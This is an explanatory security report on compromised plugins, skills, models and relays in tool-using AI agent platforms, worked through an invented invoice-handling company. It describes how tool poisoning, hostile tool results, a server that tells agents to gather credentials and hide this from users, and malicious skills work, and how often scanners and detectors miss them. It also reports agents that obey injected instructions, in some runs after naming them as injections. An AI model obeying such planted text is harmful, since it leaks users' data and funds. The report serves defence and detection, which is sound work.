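# Compromised models and plugins in tool-using AI systems: detection, containment and tabletop exercises

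## What does an agent platform consist of, and whom does it trust?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which let it read mail, query a database, edit files or send a message. An agent platform is the software that runs the model in a loop, passes the model's tool requests to the systems that carry them out, and returns the results. Few organisations build every part themselves. They rent the model from one company, install tools from several others and connect them with open-source code, so each supplier has some influence over what the agent reads and does. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, therefore draws the security boundary around the whole workflow, including the model, instructions, data, tools, memory and permissions.

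### The parts, and one company that uses them

Tarnfield Supplies, an invented wholesaler of kitchen equipment, has an agent that handles its invoices. The agent reads the invoices mailbox, queries the accounting database, sends mail to suppliers and drafts payments, which a bookkeeper releases at the bank. It makes 12 tool calls a minute, or 720 an hour, far more than anyone at Tarnfield reads. This set-up is ordinary. Microsoft's incident responders use a very similar agent to explain one kind of attack. In their example, a finance team connects three tools, one of them a third-party service for checking suppliers' bank details, and a service owner approves that service without a separate security review.

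Tarnfield's main model runs on the servers of a model provider, the organisation that hosts a model and answers requests to it. Requests reach the provider through a relay, meaning a router or gateway that forwards traffic to one or more providers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists the usual reasons for having a relay: through a single address, developers can manage keys in one place, switch between models, cut costs and fall back on a second provider when the first is down.

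A smaller model sorts incoming mail into invoices, reminders and everything else. This classifier is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run them. An outside developer fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small dataset, here of invoices) and published the result, which Tarnfield runs on its own server. The agent loop, the program that repeatedly calls the main model, depends on framework packages. These are open-source libraries that Tarnfield's developers install and update, mostly without reading the code.

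Tarnfield's tools come from three plugins, which are third-party components. All three use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools on separate servers. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026, *Breaking the Protocol*). By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). For each tool, a server supplies a name, a schema of its arguments and a tool description, the text the model reads to learn what the tool does and how to call it.

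Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) explains that an MCP server can be a program on the same machine as the agent platform or a service across the internet. Tarnfield uses both. Outside vendors run its mail and payments plugins on their own servers, while its accounting plugin is a package on the platform's machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a local plugin has the same privileges as the program that started it. Unless Tarnfield confines the accounting plugin, it can therefore open any file and copy any secret that the platform can, even if its tool description doesn't mention that access.

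Many platforms also load skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that teach an agent a task such as matching an invoice against a purchase order. In the open format published by Agent Skills, a skill is a folder with one required text file. The agent loads only each skill's name and description at startup, reads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and runs any bundled scripts after that. A reviewer who looks only at what the agent loads at startup will miss most of a skill's contents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others file by file.

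Then there are the credentials. An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with each request, and whoever has the string can use it. A token also travels with each request, but a login service issues it for a stated range of actions (its scopes) and usually for a limited time. A service account is a login that belongs to a program and not to a person. Tarnfield's agent depends on four credentials:

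| Credential | What it opens | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail authorisation, which an employee granted once on a consent screen | Reading the invoices mailbox and sending from its address | The mail plugin's vendor |
| Database service account | Queries on the accounting database | The accounting plugin |
| Relay API key | Model requests on Tarnfield's account | The agent platform; the relay's operator issued it |
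| Cloud tokens, each valid for 60 minutes | Stored invoices and payment drafts | The agent platform and the payments plugin, each with its own |

The relay's operator holds a fifth secret, its own key to the model provider, which Tarnfield neither controls nor sees. A stolen credential's scopes determine how useful it is to an attacker. *Security Best Practices* says broad scopes enlarge the blast radius, which is everything a compromised component could have reached, whether or not anyone knows that it did.

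The last part of the platform is its logs, which record prompts, tool calls and results. The mail service, the database and the relay keep their own logs, and the same action sometimes appears under different identities in different logs. For example, if a plugin forwards a token issued for another purpose, the system that receives it may log the request under the wrong identity. This is one reason MCP forbids forwarding such tokens.

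### One tool call, from request to result

A bookkeeper asks the agent whether Tarnfield still owes money on invoice 4471. The answer takes a single tool call, to the accounting plugin.

1. The platform assembles a request from Tarnfield's standing instructions, the bookkeeper's question and the descriptions of all available tools. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that its service inserts tool definitions into the system message, the part of a prompt that normally carries the operator's own instructions. Plugin vendors thus have text in a privileged place before the model reads the question. They can also change it later, since Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a server's list of tools vary over time. The maintainers of the framework packages could alter anything at this stage, because their code does the assembling.

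2. The platform sends the request to the relay over an encrypted connection, and the encryption ends there. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe what follows: the relay checks the caller's key, picks one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches the credential for that account and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. Between the two connections the whole request exists as plain text. The relay's operator can read it and rewrite it.

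3. The provider runs the model, which writes a structured request naming the tool and the argument, 4471. The model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The provider's staff, or an intruder in its systems, could read the exchange or change the output. Whoever trained or altered the model shaped that output in advance, and needs no access to the traffic.

4. The response comes back through the relay. From the outside, Xie and colleagues point out, the agent cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. Tarnfield's filters and approval screens work on whatever arrives, and its log records that version.

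5. The platform passes the call to the accounting plugin, which logs in to the database with the service account, runs a query and returns a row. The plugin's author controls both the query that actually runs and the text that comes back. A check against the tool's declared output format will catch a malformed row and let a false one through. The MCP specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but does not require it. At 12 calls a minute Tarnfield asks for human approval of payments only.

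6. The platform adds the row to the conversation and sends everything again, because each new request repeats the original messages, the model's response and the tool's result. The relay's operator and the provider now have the accounting data as well as the question. The model writes its answer, which returns by the same route.

Providers run some tools, such as web search and code execution, on their own servers. A customer usually learns of a call to one of these tools only after it has finished, which is too late for an approval step. Tarnfield uses none of these tools.

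The mail plugin had no part in this call and, if the platform follows MCP's design, received none of its text. MCP's designers intended each server to get only the information it needs, with the full conversation staying on the platform. But this separation covers only what the platform sends to servers. The results of all plugins sit together in the prompt, and Maloyan and Namiot found that the original specification did not track which server each piece came from. A hostile result from one plugin can therefore influence a call to another.

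The same study also tested a defense against attacks that cross from one server to another, using three models from 2024. Barring all data flow between servers cut the attacks' success rate from 61.3% to 8.7%, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed from 94.2% to 61.8%. Newer models may well give different figures, but this tradeoff is hard to avoid for an invoice agent, because its whole job is to carry an amount from an email to a ledger query and on to a payment draft.

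### Three kinds of compromise, and two look-alikes

In a plugin compromise, a plugin's code, its tool descriptions or the results it returns serve an attacker. The vendor may be dishonest, or someone may have taken over the vendor's release process. Malicious skills and framework packages also count as plugin compromises, because they too are outside text or code that the company chose to install. The attacker's reach depends on the component's credentials and on how far the model follows the text the component supplies.

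In a model compromise, someone has trained a backdoor into the model's parameters. A backdoor is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Tarnfield's classifier could contain one even while running on Tarnfield's own server with no outside connection. To activate it, the attacker would only need to send an email containing the trigger.

A provider or relay compromise leaves the plugins and model intact. The attacker controls the path between the platform and the model, or the servers at the far end of that path, and can read or change the traffic. Truong-Le and colleagues sort 284 attacks into eight classes, including tool manipulation, backdoors and supply-chain attacks, but have no separate class for a hostile provider or relay. Xie and colleagues study the relay closely but assume that the provider and the model behind it are honest.

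To a bookkeeper, prompt injection and ordinary model error can look the same as a compromised component. Suppose the payment draft for invoice 4471 names a bank account that is not the supplier's. The payments plugin may have swapped the number, the classifier may have passed a forged invoice because of a backdoor, or the relay's operator may have rewritten the tool call. The email may also have contained a sentence giving the agent "new" bank details, which the model obeyed. This is prompt injection, in which the model follows hostile instructions placed in ordinary content, even though every component is the one its supplier meant to ship. Or the model may have misread a digit, with no attacker involved. Truong-Le and colleagues exclude ordinary model errors from their count of attacks for that reason.

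Tarnfield's response depends on the cause. After a prompt injection, it can keep all its suppliers, but it should find the message that carried the injection, check what the agent did with it and perhaps narrow the agent's permissions. If a digit was misread, Tarnfield should correct the error and improve its checks. If a component was compromised, Tarnfield has to remove it and treat every credential the component could access as suspect.

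Prompt injection and plugin compromise can overlap. In Microsoft's example, the attacker hides instructions in a tool description, which affects the model much as a hostile email would. Truong-Le and colleagues classify such cases by the decisive mechanism, so an attack that depends on tampering with a tool's interface counts as tool manipulation. That rule also suits responders, because deleting one email does not stop a plugin that supplies the same instructions with every request. Microsoft's responders add that each action in their example is legitimate on its own: the tool is approved, the query stays within the analyst's permissions, and the data goes to a server on the allowed list. Permission checks on individual actions would therefore not detect the attack.

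### The incident response cycle

Security teams handle incidents in a cycle: prepare, detect, contain, remove the cause, recover and learn. Preparation at Tarnfield would mean keeping a current list of components, credentials and people with authority to shut things down. Containment, such as pausing the agent, stops an incident from spreading before its cause is removed. Removal might mean uninstalling a plugin or replacing a model, and recovery means bringing back a service that the company has reason to trust. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the current guidance from the US standards institute NIST, include a vendor's compromised software among their examples of an incident. They note that recovery once took a day or two and now often takes weeks or months, so teams should share lessons as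 they find them rather than at the end. They also want contracts with service providers to state who may do what in an emergency, including who may switch a service off. Tarnfield would need such terms with at least the relay's operator, the model provider and two plugin vendors.

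## What can a malicious plugin do through an agent?

A malicious plugin can deceive the model with text that leads it to make a harmful request, or bypass the model by running harmful code in response to an ordinary request. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on MCP systems, separates the two with an "observation boundary". The boundary contains everything the model receives, such as the user's request, tool descriptions and tool results, but not what servers and network connections do out of the model's view. In one test case, a server returns a success message while it opens a connection that gives an attacker remote control of the machine.

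Which defences can work depends on this distinction. Better training may teach a model to resist manipulation, and a filter may remove hostile text before the model reads it, but neither helps when the plugin does something that never appears in the model's input. In that case the customer has to restrict the plugin itself, for instance by confining its process, narrowing its credential's permissions or limiting the addresses it can contact.

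### Hidden side effects in the plugin's code

The model never sees the code behind a tool. When the model calls a malicious tool with sensible arguments, the code can do the job, use the plugin's credentials to do something extra, such as sending the arguments to a stranger or reading a file of passwords, and then return an ordinary result. A more careful model would not prevent this, because the extra act happens outside the model. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the agent applications it tested did not check whether a tool's behaviour matched its declared function.

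The first malicious MCP server that researchers reported in real use was called postmark-mcp. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software, and its owner keeps the source code of an official MCP server on GitHub. According to the security company Koi, someone copied that code and published it under the same name on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark says it had not put its own server on npm, so a developer who looked for the official plugin there would have found only the copy.

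The npm package postmark-mcp only sent email in versions up to 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied emails to an address on a domain that Koi linked to the package's developer. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September 2025, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also identifies 1.0.16 as the version that turned malicious.

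The code that Snyk published shows why an agent would not notice the blind copy. The model supplied a recipient, a subject and a body. The tool had no argument for blind copies, and the plugin added the address after receiving the model's input. The result returned to the model contained a success message, a message number, the recipient and the subject, all accurate. Koi wrote that the plugin copied every email, which is slightly too broad. In version 1.0.18, a separate tool for sending messages built from templates lacks the line that adds the address.

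Koi asked the developer for an explanation and got none. The developer then deleted the package, and by 25 September it was gone from npm. That prevented new installations, but the copies already running kept sending mail to the same address until their owners removed them.

It is unclear how many organisations lost mail. Koi estimated about 300, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that a fifth were in active use. ThaiCERT reports 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life. The one-fifth share is a guess, and a download may be an automated build or a researcher's copy. Koi also warns of tools that work normally for months before becoming malicious. By Snyk's and ThaiCERT's dates, this one became malicious after two days. Hardly anyone had had time to test it, although its many version numbers made it look established.

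### Hostile instructions in a tool description

Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated this attack in April 2025 and called it tool poisoning. It deceives the model in four steps:

1. The plugin's author adds an instruction to a tool description, with a condition for when it applies and a reason that sounds technical.
2. The platform fetches the description when it connects to the plugin, and includes it in its requests to the model.
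3. A user asks for something ordinary that meets the condition.
4. The model takes the instruction for part of how the tools work, and calls a legitimate tool in the way the attacker wants.

A poisoned tool can do harm without ever running. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that its description takes effect before anyone has used the plugin, so a rule requiring approval when the agent calls the tool comes too late.

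Suppose an attacker takes over the releases of Tarnfield's accounting plugin. The plugin's service account can only query a database, so it can't pay anyone. The attacker's update adds an instruction to the invoice lookup tool's description to use a temporary clearing account for supplier payments. A bookkeeper then asks the agent to prepare the payment for invoice 4471. The model looks up the amount and calls the payments plugin with the right supplier, the right amount and the attacker's account number. The payments plugin, which isn't compromised, drafts the payment as requested. Tarnfield's log shows routine calls to two approved tools, and the draft looks normal to the bookkeeper.

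A better model might have ignored the sentence. Tarnfield could also compare each draft's account number with a list of suppliers' accounts that no plugin can edit, which would stop the payment even if neither the model nor any person recognised the attack.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow malicious instructions in tool descriptions. They added poisoned tools alongside 353 tools from 45 public MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each with a harmless user request. An attack counted as successful only if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful act. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction.

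The most successful instructions, at 46.7%, altered one argument of a call the user wanted anyway, as in the Tarnfield example. Instructions to make an extra call succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user asked for the poisoned tool's supposed function, and 26.7% when they were attached to some other task. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder for a model to detect because the call still fits the request.

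Wording mattered a great deal. The researchers also took hostile texts written for tool results in an older benchmark and placed them in descriptions. On one small model, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written for descriptions. The older texts did not specify when the model should act. A low success rate on such a test may therefore mean only that the testers used weak attacks.

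### Hostile content in tool results

A malicious plugin can respond to a legitimate call and add instructions to the result, which the model reads before choosing its next step. Zhao and colleagues describe a flight-booking tool that books the flight and returns a message telling the agent to book a certain hotel as well. In another example, a memo tool saves the memo and returns a request to email its text to an outside address. This is the same deception as a prompt injection in an email, except that the plugin's author controls the channel and can tailor the text to the arguments of each call.

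A filter on results can keep such text from the model. But as Birhan and colleagues note, it acts after the tool has run, so it can't undo anything the plugin's code has already done.

A malicious plugin can also deceive the model by returning false data that contains no instructions. If the accounting plugin returns a row showing that Tarnfield still owes money on an invoice it has paid, the row contains nothing suspicious for the model to refuse. The model will report the debt and may draft a second payment. Training the model to resist manipulation does little to prevent this. Tarnfield would need to check the invoice against a second source, such as its bank statement.

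### A benign plugin that changes after customers trust it

People usually review a plugin once, when they install it, but a different version may run later. Zhao and colleagues describe configurations that fetch the newest version of a package at every launch, so a harmless plugin can become malicious without the customer doing anything. The change may be in the code, which bypasses the model, or in the text, which deceives it, and the original review covers neither.

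postmark-mcp changed its code. A server that changed its text appeared in August 2026, when Fogel (2026), in *Deadbugz*, a disclosure by the company Pillar Security, described a campaign to spread it. The server called itself productivity-suite and offered one tool that formatted text and another that summarised it. It kept a count of each client's tool calls. Until the count reached three, its tool descriptions were harmless. After that, the server answered requests for its tool list and its prompt templates with different text. This told the agent to look for cloud credentials, shell history, server settings and the private keys people use to log in to remote machines, and to hide the search from the user. The server also declared in advance that its tool list could change, which allows a compatible platform to fetch the new version.

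A reviewer who tried each tool once would have seen nothing wrong. If Tarnfield's agent sent this server four of its 12 calls each minute, it would reach the threshold in 45 seconds.

To spread the server, one GitHub account proposed 23 changes to other people's AI projects within 74 minutes on 10 August. Seventeen added the server's address to a project's configuration, four pointed to a hidden script on the user's machine and two were directory listings. When Fogel checked, 19 proposals were closed and four were open, and nobody had merged any of them through GitHub's normal procedure. Fogel triggered the change in the server's text with harmless requests and matched the new text to the server's public source code. These tests establish what the server does but not that a current model would obey the new text, and Fogel reports no stolen credentials.

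Fogel recommends that platforms store a fingerprint of each tool definition at approval and ask for approval again when the definition changes. This would catch Deadbugz but would have missed postmark-mcp, where only the code changed. Freezing a package at a reviewed version would have kept postmark-mcp's users on version 1.0.15. It would not stop Deadbugz, because that server carried its hostile text from the start and withheld it at first. Customers can freeze only the software they run themselves, and Tarnfield's mail and payments plugins run on their vendors' servers, where the code can change at any time.

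### Malicious skills in public registries

Skills make an attack easier to start, because the user wants the agent to follow a skill's instructions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that nothing separates a skill from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through the agent's logged-in sessions.

ClawHub is the public marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to their own email, calendars and messages. In early 2026 Koi audited all 2,857 skills there and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. Most of these contained no harmful code. Instead, their documentation listed a "prerequisite" to install first, which was a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The person deceived was often the user, who pasted the command to install it. Two other skills hid a backdoor about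 180 lines into working search code. It ran during ordinary searches, bypassing both the user and the model.

By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. This was more than double its earlier count, though the share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. According to Unit 42, Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks. One fake skill that Snyk traced, named after ClawHub itself, had 7,743 downloads when the marketplace removed it on 3 February.

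The skills.sh registry, run by the software company Vercel, holds more than a million skills, according to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs a campaign there in the summer of 2026. On 2 July an attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a look-alike GitHub account. By 5 July skills.sh was listing the copied skills, which were still identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker added an installation guide in seven places, with instructions for agents to download and run a script. On Mac and Linux machines, the script checked 127 file locations for credentials.

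The main skill files contained nothing malicious and directed the agent to the guide only when Paperclip needed installing. The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the Python registry. Others spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, but the skills stayed up for three weeks. Vercel and GitHub removed them by 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report.

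By then the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs, far more than the number of victims. The total includes installs from when the skills were still clean. It also combines installs of several related skills, many of which refer to one another, and counts repeat installs by the same user. For most of the campaign, installing a skill did not run the script until the agent opened the guide and followed it. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many people the campaign affected. It also had a service to promote around the time it published. On 6 August, Zenity (2026) launched a free service that runs skills in a contained environment, and announced that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries.

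### How often the attacks work

Attacks on tools and MCP make up the largest share of the 284 attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, and several groups have measured their success. Zhao and colleagues divided an MCP server into its parts, such as its launch settings, tools and prompt templates, derived 12 categories of attack from them, and built a malicious server for each category. They then ran ten of the servers on up to ten pairings of an application with a model, 15 times per pairing. The applications were Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor and a plain agent built with the open-source framework fast-agent. The five models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.

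| What the attacker used | Effect on the model | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Launch settings, start-up code, or the code behind a tool, data resource or prompt template | Bypassed | 100% |
| Tool results | Deceived | 100% |
| Server name and description | Deceived | 94.0% |
| Tool descriptions | Deceived | 89.3% |
| Contents of data resources | Deceived | 67.8% |
| Text of prompt templates | Deceived | 46.7% |

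Attacks that bypass the model always worked. GPT-4o followed a poisoned tool description in every trial on fast-agent but in none on Cursor. When the researchers gave fast-agent Cursor's standing instructions, the rate fell from 100% to 6.7%. A customer who writes an agent's standing instructions therefore has some influence over whether it is deceived, though this result comes from one malicious server and an old model.

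The newest measurement is by Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They tested 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 set-ups, most of them open-source frameworks for building agents. Each agent had a legitimate server with five working tools and a malicious server. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they let the tools run, and they set up their own server to see whether stolen data arrived. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of runs. In 64.9% of the successes, the evidence was that the agent had issued the attacker's tool call. In another 23.0% the agent had contacted the attacker's server, and in 12.1% a secret had reached it. Verified theft therefore happened in about 3% of all runs.

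The models gave way at very different rates, from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 gave way in 8 of 530 runs and refused outright in 223, citing the poisoned description. In 2025, by contrast, Wang and colleagues saw almost no refusals and found that more capable models were often easier to deceive. Switching on reasoning raised one small model's rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Some developers have therefore made real progress, but in some runs Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and still sent the data.

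The frameworks provided almost no protection. In nine of them, attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time, a spread no larger than chance would produce, and an inspection of the code found no intentional defence in any of the 12 set-ups. Two frameworks had lower attack success rates because of features that weren't intended as defences. Pydantic AI (16.6%) rejects tools with duplicate names, and AG2 (4.6%) limits how tools execute.

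*COPEX* reports much higher success rates for attacks. Birhan and colleagues ran 25 types of attack on nine models, 3,375 trials in all, and found an average success rate of 64.4%. Even against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacks succeeded in 44.3% of trials, about thirty times the rate that Shaikh and Montaruli report for its successor. The change of model version is unlikely to explain such a large gap. *COPEX* includes attacks through the network and the platform's own software, and one of them, which redirects the connection to a server, succeeded against every model because none could detect it. For 15 of the 25 attack types, a language model judged whether the attack had worked. Success rates from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable, and none of them measures the probability that a given company will lose data.

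*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on a related technology that lets web pages offer tools to agents. Attacks that exploited the protocol succeeded 100% of the time on the older models and 94% to 100% of the time on the newer ones. Among attacks that relied on the wording of a description, the success rate of one fell from 35% to 17%, while that of another stayed at 36%.

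For Tarnfield, a stronger model would thus reduce the risk from poisoned descriptions but would not change the risk from a plugin's code. Better frameworks may not arrive soon, since Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five.

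## How can a malicious plugin be detected?

Agent frameworks do almost nothing to stop a malicious plugin, so Tarnfield has to check plugins itself. The table lists the available checks in the order they apply, and what each can detect.

| Check | Hidden side effects in code | Hostile tool description | Hostile tool result | Change after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the publisher | Impostors only | Impostors only | Impostors only | No |
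| Scanning code and descriptions | Often, if the code is available | Under half the time | Rarely | No |
| Human review | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Pinning a version | No | No | No | Yes, in software the customer runs |
| Hashing descriptions | No | No | No | Changed text only |
| Watching outbound connections | New addresses only | New addresses only | New addresses only | New addresses only |
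| Screening tool results | No | No | Depends heavily on the detector | Hostile results only |
| Comparing calls with the task | No | Out-of-place calls only | Out-of-place calls only | Out-of-place calls only |
| Planting canary credentials | Credential theft only | Credential theft only | Credential theft only | Credential theft only |

### Before installation

The easiest check is to find out who published the plugin. Anyone who had asked Postmark whether it distributed its server through npm would have learned that postmark-mcp was an impostor. If a publisher signs its releases, a customer can also confirm that a package came from the holder of a known key and that nobody has altered it since. But a signature doesn't show what the code does. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a signed tool that read text from scanned documents, as advertised, but also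 contained hidden code that kept documents from earlier calls and inserted them into later requests.

Popularity is a poor substitute for either check. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) took a census of the public MCP registry, which held 21,643 servers in August 2026, and found no measurable correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses a scanner reported in its code.

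Scanners look for suspicious material in a plugin's code, settings or descriptions. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of their 12 attack categories, and ran two popular open-source scanners on them. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, which largely ignores code, flagged four of the 120, all with poisoned tool descriptions. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to inspect code and settings, found all ten servers with malicious start-up code and seven of the ten with malicious code behind a tool. It did worse on text, finding four of ten poisoned descriptions and two of ten servers that returned hostile results.

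Each AI-Infra-Guard scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50. The scans used GPT-4o, and a current model might well do better. mcp-scan must launch a server to scan it, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. Zhao and colleagues included no harmless servers in this test, so it did not measure false-alarm rates.

A code scanner's results also depend on the programming language. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a scanner that read code without running it flagged both Python test servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it could not properly parse JavaScript. Monitoring the servers' behaviour as they ran flagged all nine. Tarnfield could use either method only on its accounting plugin, the one it runs itself.

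Every plugin, including a remote one, has to supply its descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that checks descriptions for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Six of those nine only advised the model to use a related tool instead, which is normal in a description. The attacks that got through used other languages, invisible characters or the wording of a company policy, or put their instructions outside the description.

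Openly hostile descriptions also seem to be rare. Kraishan's scanner found none in 14,353 servers, although it could not have recognised disguised ones. The same project recovered 69,027 tool declarations from source code. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 7.2% would flag about 5,000 of them even if all were harmless.

Scanners for skills do no better. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested three of them on skills from sources excluded from its training data. Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of the malicious skills and SkillSpector caught none, though both rarely flagged harmless ones. SkillFortify caught 25.3%, but it also flagged 49.9% of the harmless skills.

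People also have trouble spotting malicious plugins. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, built a mock marketplace with 13 MCP servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning agent. Most of the participants worked or studied in software or AI. Fifteen chose at least one malicious server. The researchers then told everyone that four servers were malicious and asked them to identify which ones. One person found all four, and eight found none.

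The participant who found all four, a developer with a security background, also said that after checking permission requests the first few times, they "just approve everything by default". Nine of the 20 participants described similar habits. Someone who reviews a plugin carefully before installing it may therefore not pay attention to prompts later.

Marketplaces may not have checked the plugins they list. Song and colleagues submitted a test server to three marketplaces and stated in its documentation that it simulated malicious behaviour. All three accepted it, and one labelled it "safe to use".

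### At installation

Once Tarnfield has approved a plugin, it can pin the package to the approved version. It can also store a hash of the package, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and refuse to run a file with a different hash. However, a pinned plugin doesn't receive security fixes until somebody reviews and approves them.

The platform can hash tool descriptions and argument schemas in the same way. Suppose the mail plugin offers a tool that sends an email, with fields for the recipient, subject and body. Tarnfield approves the tool and stores the hash of its description. A month later, an attacker at the vendor adds a sentence instructing the agent to include recent bank details in every message. The new text produces a different hash, so the platform can block the tool until someone reviews the change.

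Now suppose the attacker leaves the description alone and changes the program on the vendor's server so that it saves a copy of each email before sending it. The server still supplies the approved description unchanged, so the hash matches, and the arguments and success message look normal. A hash of the program would change, but Tarnfield can't compute one because it never receives the program.

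A changed hash is also weak evidence of an attack, because plugins change often. Kraishan compared the published versions of 8,900 servers and found that 40.6% had silently changed a description, an address or something similar while keeping the same identifiers. About 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a customer's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

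Kraishan recommends pinning package hashes and the addresses of remote servers, and alerting the user to any difference. Tarnfield should also keep the approved text of each tool definition, because the registry doesn't store it and a reviewer would otherwise have nothing to compare the new version with.

### At run time

The stored hash of a tool's description is useful only if the platform checks it again, which none of the 12 set-ups that Shaikh and Montaruli inspected does. All of them request a server's tool list at most once per session, so the platform has to keep the hash between sessions. A repeated check would catch Deadbugz's new text, but not a description that was already malicious when Tarnfield approved it.

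**Outbound connections.** A firewall can restrict a local plugin to a list of approved addresses and raise an alert when it tries another. Aun and colleagues tested this kind of control on 91 variants of malicious tools. It stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's server and none of the 20 that sent it to an approved one. It would also have missed postmark-mcp, which put the blind copy in an ordinary request to Postmark, the service it was supposed to contact. When a plugin runs on a vendor's server, as in Microsoft's invoice example, the customer can't monitor its outbound connections.

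Aun and colleagues propose running each call in fresh copies of the tool, each of which receives only the data that its destination is allowed to see. With this method, they detected no leaks in 153 attack runs. However, it is meant to prevent data theft rather than detect malicious plugins, and it requires control of the machine where the plugin runs.

A sensor on that machine can also record which files a local plugin opens and which programs it starts. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected such records for 4,047 agent sessions, along with the tool lists and transcripts. Detectors generally did better with both kinds of evidence than with one. But on the most informative measures of system activity, the median malicious session looked like the median harmless one, and only the extremes differed. An alert on moderately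 unusual activity would therefore flag many harmless sessions.

**Tool results.** A hash can't reveal a malicious tool result, because results are supposed to differ from call to call. Many platforms instead use a detector, a small classifier that screens each result for hostile instructions before the model receives it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on results from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. The detectors' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. One widely used detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of harmless results on AgentDojo, enough to block 69.1% of the tasks. Another, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

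A detector's score on one benchmark did not reliably predict its score on another. With thresholds set to give 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, an older benchmark, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs' detector, the best on agent data, caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA. According to Liu, detectors work on text that resembles their training data, so Tarnfield should test one on its own agent's results before relying on it. Liu also treats these figures as upper bounds, since an attacker could tailor the text to a particular detector. These detectors also cannot recognise false data that contains no instructions.

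**Tool calls.** The platform can also check whether each call fits the user's request. If a bookkeeper asks about invoice 4471 and the agent starts reading password files, something is wrong, whether the instruction came from a tool's description or its result. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A small, fast classifier flags calls that look dangerous in themselves, and a slower model compares those with the conversation. In its tests on shell commands, 43% to 63% of calls went to the slower model, depending on the settings. For Tarnfield, that would be five to eight calls a minute.

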